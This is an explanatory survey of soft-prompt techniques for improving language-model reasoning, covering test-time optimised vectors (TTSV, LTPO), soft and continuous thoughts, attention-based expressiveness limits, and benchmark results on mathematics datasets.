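# Soft prompt methods for reasoning in language models: test-time optimisation, soft chain-of-thought and latent reasoning compared

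## What is a soft prompt, and what is it meant to do for reasoning?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that researchers place in a language model's input alongside the ordinary text. The vectors need not match any word. The idea became popular in 2021 as a way to adapt a large model to a task using few resources and without changing the model itself. Since late 2024, a group of methods has used the same sort of vector to make models better or quicker at problems that take several steps, mostly in mathematics. The evidence comes mainly from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the results may not hold for larger models.

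### Tokens, vectors and next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and it first replaces each token in the text with its embedding. A stack of layers then turns the embeddings into new vectors called hidden states. Each layer produces one hidden state for each position in the text.

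Layers pass information between positions by attention. At each position, a layer assigns weights that add up to one across that position and all earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of the information held there. In "Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more, so she has", the computation at the last word can draw heavily on "3", "4" and "more" and hardly at all on "Ann". Soft prompts can work because attention handles a vector that stands for no word in the same way as one from the embedding table.

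The model predicts the next token from h, the last layer's hidden state at the final position. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) gives this step as softmax(Wh). The matrix W turns h into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token according to a rule, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

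Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer. Temperature sampling draws a token at random from probabilities that a number called the temperature has sharpened or flattened. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of four to one. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of that ratio, giving two to one, or about 0.67 and 0.33. A temperature of 0.5 squares it, giving sixteen to one. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

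A model that has to answer at once must do all its working in one pass through its layers. Chain of thought loosens that limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer, with each step becoming input for what follows. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model multiplies 43 by 34 by first writing that 43 × 30 is 1,290 and 43 × 4 is 172, then adding the two to get 1,462. The technique works well, but it uses many tokens. When Zhang and colleagues ran the open model QwQ-32B with ordinary chain of thought, its correct solutions averaged about 1,560 tokens on grade-school problems and about 12,100 on hard competition problems.

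### A cheap substitute for fine-tuning

In 2021 the usual way to fit a model to a task was fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights using examples of the task and stores the result as a separate copy. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, kept the model frozen, meaning that they left its weights unchanged, and changed its context instead. Context affects what a model predicts. For example, "Obama" becomes much more likely after "Barack". The best context for a task might not consist of words, so they used an optimiser to find a prefix of vectors that later positions could attend to as if they were "virtual tokens". With the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a prefix of about 250,000 trained numbers did about as well as full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences. With a different model, the method did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles.

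Li and Liang put trained vectors into every layer of the model. Quality was much lower when they trained vectors only at the input layer. With ten input vectors, BLEU, a score of overlap with reference texts, fell from 69.7 to 62.2 on one of the table datasets. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that this simpler input-only form, which they called prompt tuning, is enough once the model is large. Most of the reasoning methods below also work at the input.

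*Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) describes the training loop, which starts by attaching, say, 20 vectors to the front of every embedded example. The frozen model makes its prediction, and a loss function compares this with the correct answer. Training then propagates the error back through the network but updates only the 20 vectors. With 100 vectors, a frozen T5 model of 11 billion parameters matched a fully fine-tuned one on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Smaller T5 models did not match their fine-tuned versions. The largest model also did well with much shorter prompts, and a five-vector prompt for it contains only 20,480 numbers.

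Lester and Constant argue that a soft prompt is so effective with so few numbers because it can condense the information about a task in a labelled dataset of thousands or millions of examples, while a prompt in words has room for fewer than 50. This explanation is hard to doubt for these tasks, because Lester and colleagues left the task names out of the inputs. Apart from the layout of the examples, the trained vectors were almost the only thing that could indicate which task an input belonged to and what form the answer should take.

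### Turning the idea to reasoning

A mathematics problem already states the task, and a model trained to follow instructions can often solve it unaided, so it is less obvious what a soft prompt could add. The methods that appeared from late 2024 use soft prompts for different purposes.

Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, argue that most tokens in a written chain of thought are there for fluency and only a few need real planning, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each. Their method, Coconut (December 2024), feeds the model's last hidden state back as its next input instead of converting it to a word. They call this vector a continuous thought and argue that it can hold several possible next steps at once. Zhang and colleagues object that sampling commits the model to one branch every time it picks a token. Their method, Soft Thinking, feeds back a soft token instead, which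 is a mixture of word embeddings weighted by their probabilities.

Coconut needs the whole model to be trainable. *SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this because retraining a capable model can damage abilities it already has. Instead, a small helper model writes vectors, called soft thoughts, into the prompt of a frozen main model. Two later methods need no training set and optimise the vectors on the test problems, without seeing the answers. TTSV, from *Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2025), tunes one set of vectors for a whole benchmark, while LTPO, from *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025), optimises a new set for each problem. Both are guided by the model's own certainty. Kang and colleagues say they want only to activate abilities the model already has, not to teach it anything new.

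Some soft prompts are untrained and serve as controls. Ye and colleagues tested untuned placeholders. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) goes further and uses randomly generated soft prompts.

In the table, a prefix comes before the prompt text, an infix inside it and a suffix after it.

| Family | Example | Who or what supplies the vectors | Where they go | What is trained | Reasoning still in words? |
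|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors optimised at test time | TTSV (Kang and colleagues) | An optimiser, once per test set | Prefix of 20 vectors | The vectors | Yes |
| Vectors optimised at test time | LTPO (Ye and colleagues) | An optimiser, anew for each problem | After the problem's text | The vectors | Yes |
| Soft thoughts | SoftCoT (Xu and colleagues) | A fixed helper model, anew for each problem | Infix | A projection from the helper's vectors to the main model's | Yes, after the soft thoughts |
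| Soft tokens | Soft Thinking (Zhang and colleagues) | The model's own next-token probabilities | In place of the written reasoning | Nothing | No, only the final answer |
| Continuous thoughts | Coconut (Hao and colleagues) | The model's own last hidden state | After the question, in place of reasoning steps | The whole model | In part or not at all |
| Blank vectors (control) | Untuned placeholders (Ye and colleagues) | The embedding table's entry for an unknown word | After the problem's text | Nothing | Yes |
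| Random vectors (control) | Random soft prompts (*From Noise to Diversity*) | A random-number generator | Prefix or suffix | Nothing | Yes |

*From Noise to Diversity* classifies LTPO's vectors as an infix, although Ye and colleagues describe them as added to the end of the prompt.

A few methods span several of these rows or fall outside them. *Self-SoftCoT* uses the frozen model itself, rather than a helper, to generate the soft thoughts. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt and colleagues) trains models on soft tokens with reinforcement learning, whereas Soft Thinking involves no training. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but to train a pool of prefixes in advance on problems with known answers, so its method descends directly from prompt tuning. LatentSeek, introduced in *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), is a borderline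 case because it adjusts the hidden states behind the start of the model's own chain of thought and then decodes them into tokens, so the input contains only ordinary tokens.

### The benchmarks and Pass@N

Three sets of mathematics problems recur throughout this literature.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems from a larger collection called MATH.
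- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder contest. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 papers, with 30 problems each.

Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 percentage points, so solving one or two more changes the score noticeably. Ye and colleagues report that LTPO raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 10.00% to 16.67% on AIME 2024, an increase from three problems solved to five. GSM8K and MATH-500 are easier, and strong models have almost no room to improve on them. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, QwQ-32B scored 96.67% on GSM8K and 97.66% on MATH-500 with ordinary chain of thought alone. The useful comparisons on these two sets therefore involve smaller or weaker models.

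Most papers report accuracy on a single attempt. Some also report Pass@N, the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves five of ten problems and never solves the other five, while a second model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Both average 50% on a single attempt, but the first model's Pass@4 is still 50%, while the second's is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. Pass@N therefore reflects variety among a model's attempts, which single-attempt accuracy misses.

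To estimate Pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random choice of k answers includes at least one correct one. Zhang and colleagues give the formula as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With four answers of which one is correct, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Pass@k can be higher than the accuracy a user would see, because a user who does not know the answer still has to find the right one among the attempts. With greedy decoding, extra attempts help only if the input changes between them, for example by drawing a new random soft prompt each time.

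### Learned content or injection itself

The methods in the table differ in almost everything, but most of the work behind them assumes that the vectors help because of the information they contain. In TTSV, LTPO and SoftCoT, this is information that training or optimisation has put into the vectors. Soft Thinking trains nothing, so there the assumption has to be about the mixture of candidate words that the model computes during inference. The assumption comes from prompt tuning, where it was natural because the vectors had to tell the model what the task was. It is much less secure for a model that can already tell from the prompt what it has to do.

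*From Noise to Diversity* offers a rival explanation: the gain may come from injection itself, the act of placing extra vectors in the input, whatever they contain. The paper argues that earlier work did not analyse this possibility. That is a little unfair to Ye and colleagues, who included their untuned placeholders to isolate the effect of optimisation, but it is a fair criticism of the more usual comparison. Kang and colleagues' best-known result, a rise from 51.0% to 74.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compares 20 optimised vectors with no vectors at all, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the vectors' content and how much from their presence.

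A content test can help show whether a gain comes from what the vectors have learned or simply from injecting vectors. It keeps the number and position of the vectors fixed and replaces or scrambles their values. Accuracy should fall back towards the level without any vectors if the learned content produces the gain, and stay about the same if injection does. The result could also differ between methods, or only part of a gain could survive. Coconut is harder to test this way than TTSV or LTPO because its training changes the whole model along with the vectors, so a drop in accuracy might mean only that the model had become used to a certain kind of input.

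## What can an injected vector change inside a transformer?

An injected vector can affect the rest of the text only through attention, because the other main part of each transformer layer, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes every position separately. We therefore start with a single attention head. Each layer contains several heads, and each computes its own attention weights.

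### One attention head

An attention head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position it can attend to, then scales the results to get scores. The weight on each of these positions is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each score. The output is the weighted average of the values.

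Suppose the head can attend to two real tokens, for which e raised to the score is 3 and 1. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the output is (1.5, 0.5). Now add an injected vector for which e raised to the score is 1 and the value is (−1, 3). The sum rises from 4 to 5, so the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the output becomes:

0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) + 0.2 × (−1, 3) = (1, 1)

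There is a shorter way to the same answer. Let w be the total attention on the injected vectors, here 0.2. Then:

new output = (1 − w) × old output + contribution of the injected vectors

The contribution is the sum of the injected vectors' values, each multiplied by its weight. In the example, 0.8 × (1.5, 0.5) is (1.2, 0.4), and adding 0.2 × (−1, 3) gives (1, 1) again. *From Noise to Diversity* uses this identity to analyse random vectors, but it also holds for trained ones. It limits the direct influence of injected vectors, because the contribution can be no longer than w times the longest injected value vector.

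The injected vector changes only the sum by which the head divides, so the two real tokens lose attention weight but keep their ratio of three to one. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) treats this trade-off between prefix and text as a flaw of prefix-tuning and proposes taking the prefix out of the softmax.

### A bias in a fixed direction

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived a limit on prefixes from the same algebra in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* A trained prefix is the same for every input, so its value vector is too. In the example, the added term always points along (−1, 3), and the text affects only its size, through w. At another position, where the old output is (0.4, 1.6) and w is 0.5, the new output is (0.2, 0.8) + (−0.5, 1.5), or (−0.3, 2.3). Petrov and colleagues call this a bias in a constant direction, though strictly each output moves towards the point (−1, 3), because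 the old output also shrinks.

The prefix also cannot change the relative attention among the real tokens. If a head gives "salad" the most weight when it processes "tomato", no prefix can make it give another word of the text more weight. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues confirmed both properties in the first layer of LLaMA, an open model from Meta.

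In principle, a longer prefix can change the bias in more ways. With 20 vectors, the bias can vary within a space of up to 20 dimensions, depending on how the head divides its attention among them. But Petrov and colleagues found that this division hardly changed between inputs, so the trained prefixes used little of the space. This may partly explain why performance in Li and Liang's experiments stopped improving beyond 10 vectors for turning tables into text and 200 for summarising.

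To see what a bias can do, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. One learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix scored 0% on descending order. The attention weights show that the prefix failed because the model had learned to put most weight on the smallest digits first, and descending order needs the reverse.

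A second model had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. Training a one-vector prefix for a task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the model probably computes all four answers in parallel and that the bias from the prefix influences which one it outputs.

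They also tested prefixes on two new tasks in a deeper model with the same four skills. A 12-vector prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting up and then adding one, which combines two of the skills. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which needs a new skill. In a four-layer model, LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weight matrices, reached 92% on this counting task. A 12-vector prefix with exactly as many trained numbers scored 0%, so having too few trainable numbers can't explain the failure.

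A prefix can therefore elicit skills or combine them, but it struggles to teach new ones. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) find a similar limit in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence that the model conditions on. In this account, some target tasks are out of reach unless the weights change.

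This is less restrictive for mathematics than it sounds, because a model trained on a great deal of mathematics has many skills to combine. Petrov and colleagues also leave open how far their toy results apply to large models. Kang and colleagues cite the theorem in support of TTSV, while *From Noise to Diversity* cites it as a reason to doubt that trained vectors work as intended. Kang and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because TTSV is only meant to select an existing skill. But the theorem can't show that optimisation finds a useful bias, and a random vector also produces a bias.

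### Depth and position

The result is exact for one attention layer whose other inputs stay the same, which in practice means the first layer. In later layers, the prefix has already changed the hidden states of the real tokens, so their queries and keys also change.

Petrov and colleagues analysed how a prefix affects two attention layers with nothing in between. Let a and b be the attention that two positions give the prefix in the first layer. The second layer's score between those positions then has four parts. The first depends only on a, b and the prefix's value vector. The second also depends on the text at one position, and the third on the text at the other. The fourth is the original score multiplied by (1 − a)(1 − b).

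The prefix can therefore change which tokens get the most weight in the second layer, for instance by raising the scores of all tokens with a certain feature. Unlike fine-tuning, it can't change the rule that matches the content of one position with that of another. Kang and colleagues say that TTSV preserves the relative attention among the input tokens, but this is exactly true only in the first layer. Their claim that vectors at the input guide the whole computation depends on the later layers, where the prefix can change relative attention.

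The effect of an injected vector depends on its position as well as its depth. A prefix comes before the problem and cannot attend to it, so its hidden states at every layer are the same for all problems. Vectors placed after the problem attend to it, so from the second layer on their values depend on the problem and the bias no longer has a fixed direction. Petrov and colleagues say that their theorem need not hold for soft prompts used as suffixes, and they leave open whether suffixes are more expressive.

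The theorem therefore fits TTSV, which uses one prefix for a whole benchmark, much better than the other methods. LTPO's vectors come after the problem, and both LTPO and SoftCoT produce new vectors for each problem, so even the values in the first layer aren't constant. *From Noise to Diversity* applies the fixed-direction limit to soft prompts in general, although its own random vectors are a suffix by default.

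A drawback of a suffix is that it can't alter the hidden states of the problem, because the problem comes before it. Li and Liang found that trained vectors placed between the input and the output did worse than a prefix, although their tasks were not reasoning tasks.

### Can a long enough prompt do anything?

Other theoretical results, on what the best possible soft prompt could achieve, look far less restrictive. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a specially constructed transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of sequence-to-sequence functions, given the right prompt. The paper also identifies datasets that prompt tuning can't learn on other transformers.

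Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head is enough to approximate continuous functions of one input vector. The prefix acts as a lookup table with smoothing between the entries. Each prefix vector stores a point and the desired output at that point. The head gives most weight to the stored points nearest the input, so it returns roughly the right output.

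For nine-dimensional inputs, the smallest that Petrov and colleagues' theorem covers, the bound on the prefix's length grows as the 378th power of one over the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by more than 10^113. They note that a tighter bound may exist, and that real training is unlikely to produce the weights they assume.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They take a single attention layer with random, untrained weights and solve linear equations for the soft prompt. The prompt makes the layer imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical method that predicts the value at a new point by averaging known values, with more weight on nearer ones. Each known value takes one vector. This requires far fewer vectors than the earlier proof, but the number still grows quickly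 with dimension. For a ten-dimensional function with a bounded slope, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many vectors, and the vectors also have to be longer.

These proofs are compatible with the fixed-direction result. In the single-head constructions, the injected vectors receive nearly all the attention, so w is close to 1 and very little of the old output remains. The rest of the output is a mixture of the values stored in the prompt, which can vary greatly with the input when there are many vectors. Writing such a prompt requires already knowing the function's values at many points, so these constructions don't help with a mathematics problem whose answer is unknown.

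The proofs led Petrov and colleagues to soften their claim. The abstract of *When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?* in an Oxford repository describes soft prompting and prefix-tuning as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. The April 2024 version, which came after their universality proof, replaces "strictly" with "potentially".

*Ask, and it shall be given* similarly proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Like the first universality proofs, it does not establish what a given pretrained model can do.

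Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, show that the number of input–output pairs any transformer can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the vectors' size is bounded, there is also a ceiling that a longer prompt cannot raise. They sharply criticise constructed examples, and calculate that the construction in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* would need a prompt of length more than 10^(10^640) to memorise two short pairs. The toy experiments are probably a better guide than the universality theorems to what 20 vectors can do in front of a real model.

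### How attention to the vectors fades

The direct influence of injected vectors depends on w, which tends to fall as the model writes. Let L be the number of injected vectors and n the number of real tokens that the head can attend to. *From Noise to Diversity* defines the gap g between the two groups as the logarithm of the average of e^score over the real tokens, minus the same quantity for the injected vectors. An average real token therefore gets e^g times as much attention as an average injected vector.

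Count the attention on an average injected vector as one unit. The injected vectors then have L units in total and the real tokens have n·e^g, which gives:

w = L / (L + n·e^g)

With 20 vectors, 100 real tokens and a gap of 2.5, e^g is about 12.2 and w is 20/1,238, or about 1.6%. If the model then writes another 500 tokens and the gap widens to 3, e^g rises to about 20.1 and w falls to 20/12,071, or about 0.17%. Most of this fall comes from the longer text, since w would have dropped to 0.27% even if the gap had stayed at 2.5.

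A prefix, by contrast, can receive a large share of attention from the first tokens of the problem, because they have few other real tokens to attend to. If the gap were again 2.5, the first token would give 62% of its attention to a 20-vector prefix. Later tokens can then attend to these early positions, whose hidden states the prefix has already changed.

*From Noise to Diversity* measured the gap in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it solved MATH-500 problems with a random suffix. The table shows the gap at three stages of the written solution, averaged over heads and problems.

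| Layers, from input to output | First fifth of the solution | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 2.56 | 4.66 | 6.74 |
| Second fifth | 2.45 | 3.16 | 3.26 |
| Third fifth | 3.47 | 3.63 | 3.17 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Last fifth | 4.34 | 7.65 | 9.75 |

The gap widened a lot in the layers nearest the input and output but changed little in the middle layers, so any fading there must come mostly from the text getting longer.

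According to the paper, putting an average gap into the formula does not generally give the average attention, because the formula holds for each head and position separately. For example, with 20 injected vectors and 600 real tokens, two heads with gaps of 0 and 6 give the vectors 3.2% and 0.008% of their attention, an average of 1.6%. Using the average gap of 3 gives 0.17%, about a tenth of that. A few heads with small gaps can account for most of the influence, so the worked percentages above illustrate the formula and don't estimate what happens in a real model.

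If the injected vectors change one of the first words of a solution, that word stays in the text and affects everything after it, even once attention to the vectors has faded. *From Noise to Diversity* uses this early effect to explain why random vectors diversify solutions, though it describes the single-head analysis as a local diagnosis and not a complete causal account.

### A bias, extra positions and extra steps

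Besides adding a bias, each injected vector adds a position at which the model runs all its layers. If the position comes after the problem, its hidden states can gather information from the problem, and later positions can attend to the result. This gives the model extra working space, whatever the vector contained at the start. Researchers designed pause tokens, which are learnable tokens inserted into the input, to provide this extra computation. A prefix can't provide it, because its positions never attend to the problem and so compute the same thing for every problem.

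Activation steering can also introduce the bias without adding positions, by directly changing the hidden states of existing tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) examines when such edits can reproduce the effect of added prompt tokens on attention, and proposes applying the edits only over a short span starting at the prompt's last token.

A transformer processes extra positions in parallel, so they don't lengthen the longest chain of computation. In a model with 30 layers, information passes through at most 30 layers before the next output, even with 20 added vectors. Feeding an output back as input does lengthen the chain. After five such steps, the sixth pass can build on the results of all the earlier ones, so the chain is up to 180 layers long. This takes more time because the passes must run one after another.

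Coconut and Soft Thinking get these sequential steps by feeding vectors back into the model. Ordinary chain of thought gets them too, but it reduces each output to a single word before feeding it back. The argument for the vector methods is that a vector can carry more information than a word.

With TTSV, LTPO and SoftCoT, the model still reasons in words, so it already has sequential steps, and the vectors can only change how it uses them. LTPO and SoftCoT add some computation on the problem before the model starts writing, so their vectors could in principle carry partial results, unlike a prefix shared by a whole benchmark.

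These differences affect how to interpret a content test. Scrambling the vectors changes the bias but keeps the number of positions the same. If a suffix method keeps its accuracy after scrambling, the extra positions might explain it, or the model might benefit from a bias in almost any direction. With a prefix, the extra positions can't compute anything about the problem, so the second explanation is much more likely.

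## How are soft prompts optimised at test time?

Prompt tuning adjusts its vectors by comparing the model's output with correct answers. Those answers aren't available at test time, so a method needs another way to tell whether a change is an improvement. TTSV and LTPO use the model's certainty about its next tokens, while LatentSeek has the model grade its own solutions. *SLOT* (2025) measures how well the model predicts the words of the prompt. *Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) avoids optimisation at test time by calculating one vector in advance from solutions that have already been graded.

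| Method | What it changes | Signal | When it optimises | Writes text while optimising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSV | 20 vectors before the prompt | Entropy of the generated tokens | Once per test set | Yes, usually up to 256 tokens per problem |
| LTPO | 2 to 10 vectors after the problem | Next-token probabilities at those vectors | For each problem, 5 to 20 steps | No |
| LatentSeek | Last-layer hidden states behind the start of a written solution | The model's grade for its own solution | For each problem, typically up to 10 steps | Yes, a full solution at every step |
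| SLOT | One vector added to every last-layer hidden state | How well the model predicts the prompt | For each problem, 3 steps | No |
| Amortized Latent Steering | One vector added to some hidden states in the second-to-last layer | Difference between correct and incorrect solutions | Never at test time | No |

Only TTSV and LTPO optimise soft prompts in the strict sense. The other three methods change hidden states without adding positions to the input, but their controls help show how much the optimisation itself contributes.

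### TTSV: one prefix for a whole benchmark

Kang and colleagues start from the premise that a model using the right abilities for a task will be more certain of its predictions. TTSV therefore looks for a prefix that lowers the entropy of what the model writes. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20 starting vectors at random. For Qwen models, each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For Llama models, the mean and variance match those of the token embeddings in the data.
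2. Put the vectors in front of the embedded text of 16 test problems.
3. Let the frozen model write an answer to each problem, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and stopping after 256 tokens.
4. Calculate the entropy of the model's prediction at every token it wrote, and average over all the tokens in the batch.
5. Propagate this average back through the frozen model and adjust only the 20 vectors.
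6. Go through the whole test set 20 times in this way, then keep the vectors fixed and use them for every problem.

If p(v) is the probability of token v at step t, the entropy at that step is:

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The loss is the mean of the entropy H_t over all generated tokens, and it does not depend on whether the answer is correct. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

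The AdamW optimiser trains the soft prompt, adapting its step size for each number. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 over 20 passes, or about 640 updates on MATH-500. Kang and colleagues describe the method as needing no access to internal gradients. This is misleading because, although the model's weights stay frozen, the error signal still has to travel back through every layer to reach the input.

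Llama models needed a lower learning rate. At 0.001, the entropy collapsed within the first few updates and the vectors learned little, so Kang and colleagues used 0.000005, which leaves the vectors very close to their starting values.

Final answers can be up to 3,072 tokens long, so with the 256-token limit, the loss for a longer solution covers only the opening, where the model sets up the problem, and not the result. Kang and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, and to 2,048 for AIME24. After optimisation, they switched to greedy decoding.

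### Large gains on one family of models

The table gives percentage accuracy without and with TTSV. AMC23 has 40 problems from a school competition, Minerva Math has undergraduate science and mathematics problems, OlympiadBench has olympiad problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. A dash marks a combination that Kang and colleagues do not report.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
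|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.4 → 68.4 | 51.0 → 74.4 | 50.6 → 49.4 | 51.8 → 60.2 |
| AMC23 | – | 42.5 → 65.0 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 37.5 → 40.0 |
| Minerva Math | – | 12.9 → 22.8 | 17.3 → 17.6 | 24.6 → 25.4 |
| OlympiadBench | – | 16.7 → 29.8 | 11.6 → 14.2 | 18.1 → 30.7 |
| AIME24 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 23.3 | – | 56.7 → 60.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.3 → 29.8 | 28.8 → 31.8 | – | 41.9 → 48.0 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained the most, while Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.4 points on average. In *Beyond Confidence*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they ran TTSV themselves. TTSV raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 52.2% to 71.0% on MATH-500, but lowered Llama's average over five benchmarks by 0.7 points.

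Gu and colleagues also sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often each model solved them in eight attempts without a prefix. Among the problems each model had solved at most twice, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 46.7% with a prefix optimised only for confidence, and Llama solved 9.7%. Qwen2.5-Math therefore seems to have had much more ability than Llama that the ordinary prompt didn't bring out, possibly because of the prompt's format. This fits the idea that a prefix selects skills the model already has rather than teaching it new ones.

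Without TTSV, Qwen3-4B scored higher on AIME24 than on MATH-500, although AIME is much harder. This is probably because Kang and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens per answer on AIME24 but only 3,072 on MATH-500, which is short for a model that reasons at length. If the limit cut off many solutions, a prefix that made the model finish sooner would raise accuracy without improving its reasoning. Kang and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so this explanation remains a guess.

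Kang and colleagues also compared TTSV with a method that minimises entropy by changing all the model's weights. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that method gained an average of 14.1 points over four benchmarks, compared with 17.2 for TTSV. Its accuracy also fell late in training, whereas with TTSV both the loss and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B levelled off. They think that changing the weights can make a model confidently wrong, and that freezing them protects against this. The collapse they saw on Llama at the higher learning rate shows that the protection is limited.

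### What the TTSV ablations suggest

Kang and colleagues tried prefixes of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 vectors with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. Accuracy rose with prefix length up to 20 vectors, then fell at 40. They suggest that a longer prefix is harder to optimise and may draw attention away from the problem. Even a single vector gave a substantial gain. One vector for this model contains 1,536 numbers, and the same vector is used for all 500 problems, so it seems unlikely to contain much mathematics.

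The prefixes also transferred well. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a prefix optimised on MATH-500 raised AMC23 accuracy from 42.5% to 62.5%, solving only one problem fewer than a prefix optimised on AMC23 itself. On Minerva Math it reached 26.5%, compared with 22.8% for Minerva's own prefix. Kang and colleagues suggest that the MATH-500 prefix may happen to activate an ability that Minerva needs. It may also have done better because MATH-500 has more problems and so allows more updates. Either way, the prefix can't depend much on the particular problems it was optimised on.

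Results from the per-problem variant support the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues optimised a separate prefix for each problem with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and MATH-500 accuracy rose only from 39.4% to 43.4%, compared with 68.4% for one shared prefix. If TTSV worked by finding information that helps with a particular problem, the separate prefixes should have done better. A shared prefix is optimised with more updates on more varied text, which should make it more likely to improve answers in general. The comparison isn't decisive, because Kang and colleagues do not give the number of updates per problem.

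Their explanation is that the later layers amplify the small bias that the prefix introduces in the first layer. As evidence, they compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without the prefix on 20 Minerva problems. The two sets were close together at layer 0 and further apart at layers 10, 20 and 27.

This evidence is weak. The plots use t-SNE, which draws many-dimensional data in two dimensions, keeping neighbouring points together where possible. It doesn't reliably preserve distances, so gaps in different plots can't safely be compared. Hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude from layer to layer, which can enlarge the absolute shift even if the relative shift stays the same. The most important weakness is the lack of a comparison with an unoptimised prefix, whose effect might grow in the same way.

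A separate plot of the final layer shows that prefixes optimised on different benchmarks moved the hidden states into overlapping regions. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap helps explain why the prefixes transfer well. Such overlap would be expected if the prefixes all led the model to answer in much the same way.

### LTPO: new vectors for each problem

LTPO optimises its vectors without writing out a solution. Ye and colleagues add K placeholder tokens to the end of the prompt and take their embeddings as the starting vectors. In the prompt, they tell the model that these tokens contain compressed reasoning that might be useful, and that it can ignore them if they aren't.

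Each step has three parts. LTPO first adds random noise to the current vectors to get a candidate. Next it runs the model once on the problem and the candidate, and calculates a reward from the predictions at the K positions. Finally it moves the current vectors a little in the direction of the noise, and further if the reward was higher. With H for the current vectors, ε for the noise, σ for its standard deviation, R for the reward and η for the learning rate, the update is:

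new H = H + η × R × ε/σ²

This is a form of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that tries random changes to estimate which direction improves the reward. The reward has a gradient with respect to the vectors almost everywhere, although Ye and colleagues say they need REINFORCE because the reward isn't differentiable. TTSV backpropagates a similar quantity. The practical advantage of REINFORCE is that it needs only forward passes, which take less memory than backpropagation.

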